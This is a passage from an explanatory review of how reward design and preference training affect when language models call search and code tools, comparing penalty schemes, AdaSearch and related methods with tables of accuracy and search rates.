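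The same thing happens with other tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, which runs code the model writes. When training rewarded only the final answer, tool use by a model with seven billion parameters rose from 2.2 rounds per problem to 6.8.

Developers can discourage this by penalizing searches, but the details of the penalty matter. Lin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. "Charge on right answers" subtracts 0.05 points per search, but only from right answers. IKEA, an earlier method, gives right answers a larger bonus if they used fewer searches and gives wrong answers a small bonus if the model searched. "Decision bonus" adds half a point if the model searched when it needed to or skipped the search when it didn't. The researchers judged whether the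 model needed to search by how often it could answer without searching before this training.

| Points earned | Right, no search | Right, one search | Wrong, no search | Wrong, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge on right answers | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| IKEA | 1.2 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Decision bonus, search needed | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decision bonus, search not needed | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

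AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues' own method, does not penalize searches. It first trains the model to answer questions both with and without search. It then has the model judge whether it can answer from memory, and rewards judgements that match how often the model was right without searching. The table gives average results over seven sets of questions.

| | Right answers | Searches per question | Error rate among skips |
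|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 38.1% | 1.64 | hardly ever skipped |
| Charge on right answers | 33.2% | 0.77 | 64% |
| Decision bonus | 34.1% | 1.00 | 58% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 55% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 55% |

The penalty applied to right answers halved the number of searches, but accuracy fell by about 5 points, and 64% of the answers given without a search were wrong. Lin and colleagues' other results imply a miss rate of roughly 37% for this model and 16% for AdaSearch, though the published averages weight the question sets differently, so these figures are approximate. Even AdaSearch was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered without searching. Strict matching against the reference answers somewhat inflates all these error rates.

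Increasing the search penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 points cut searches further, from 0.77 to 0.67 per question. The model did not get better at choosing when to search, as the error rate among skips stayed at 64%.

The model trained with the search penalty also did badly on questions that no model could answer from memory. It correctly searched on only 43% of them, compared with 97% for IKEA and 100% for AdaSearch. Some of the other 57% may have ended in abstentions instead of false answers.

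It isn't obvious why such a small penalty does so much harm. If a search would raise the chance of a right answer from 20% to 70%, the expected reward is 0.2 without the search and 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 with it, so the model should still search. But training uses only a limited number of attempts at each question, here 15, and some right answers are lucky guesses. A lucky guess earns 1 point, more than the 0.95 for a right answer the model looked up. A wrong answer earns nothing whether or not the model searched, so the model gets no credit for trying to find the answer.

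Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *ProMMSearchAgent*, that the search penalty used to train an earlier agent for questions about images applies even when the agent has to search. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which describes that agent, claims that training taught it to recognise the limits of its knowledge and search only when needed.

Calling this a contradiction is too strong. An agent that really needs a search gets no reward if it skips it, so it still does better by searching and taking the penalty. But the penalty makes necessary searches less rewarding than they should be, and when a guess has a fair chance of being right, it can make guessing the better option.

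Their alternative resembles the decision bonus. Before training, they have the model try each question eight times without tools, and label the question as needing a search if every attempt fails. The agent then earns extra reward when its decision whether to search matches the label, even if its final answer is wrong. The agent got 63.1% right on one set of questions and 55.2% on another, compared with 58.0% and 43.9% for MMSearch-R1. It also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.

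Penalizing tool calls in right answers seems to do less damage in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues also subtracted 0.05 points per tool call from right answers. Their seven-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 rounds of tool use per problem to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell by only about 1 point. A model can often replace a Python calculation with its own reasoning, but it can't work out an obscure author's name by reasoning.

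All these examples use rewards for right answers, not people's preferences, but preference training can also push tool use in either direction. *Thomson* (2026) further trains a large model using DPO on pairs of continuations, partly to correct its failure to use available tools. Some of the pairs teach the model to call a retrieval tool before answering.

Zeng and colleagues did the reverse, building pairs in which the preferred solution used about one tool call at most and the rejected one used far more. DPO on these pairs cut tool use by 83% in one model and 23% in another, and both became slightly more accurate. The effect of preference training on tool use therefore depends on which answers the developers, or the people they ask, prefer.

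### Whether higher confidence stops the search

If software searches only when a model's stated confidence is below a threshold, preference training that raises confidence without improving accuracy can make it skip more of the searches it needs. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers, 20 with 60% confidence and 20 with 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the system searches for the first 20. If preference training raises the model's confidence to 90% on all 40 without changing its answers, the system searches for none of them, and its miss rate rises from 50% to 100%.

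A developer could raise the threshold to compensate, but this would work only if the model still gives higher confidence ratings to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary PPO weakened this ability too, so a new threshold would only partly solve the problem.

The effect is much less certain when the model calls the search tool itself. Models' requests for help match their confidence only loosely, and a model can contain a signal that it needs a search and still not search. So preference training could make a model sound more confident without changing how often it searches. It could also make the model search more, if people prefer answers with sources.

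No one appears to have published an experiment that varies preference training and counts overconfident skips. Zeng and colleagues' test of DPO comes closest, but they trained the models to use fewer tools, worked with Python instead of search, and didn't report how often a skipped call led to a wrong answer. They found that, before this training, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often failed to call the tool on problems they almost never solved without it. They attribute this to the models wrongly believing they had solved the problem, but they didn't test whether preference training had caused it.

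The models that Leng and colleagues trained would suit such an experiment because they share a starting point and differ mainly in their rewards. Researchers could give each version the same search tool and compare how often it skips the search on questions that every version gets wrong without searching. If the argument is right, the version trained with ordinary PPO should skip more of those searches than the version before preference training, and correcting the reward should remove at least part of the increase.
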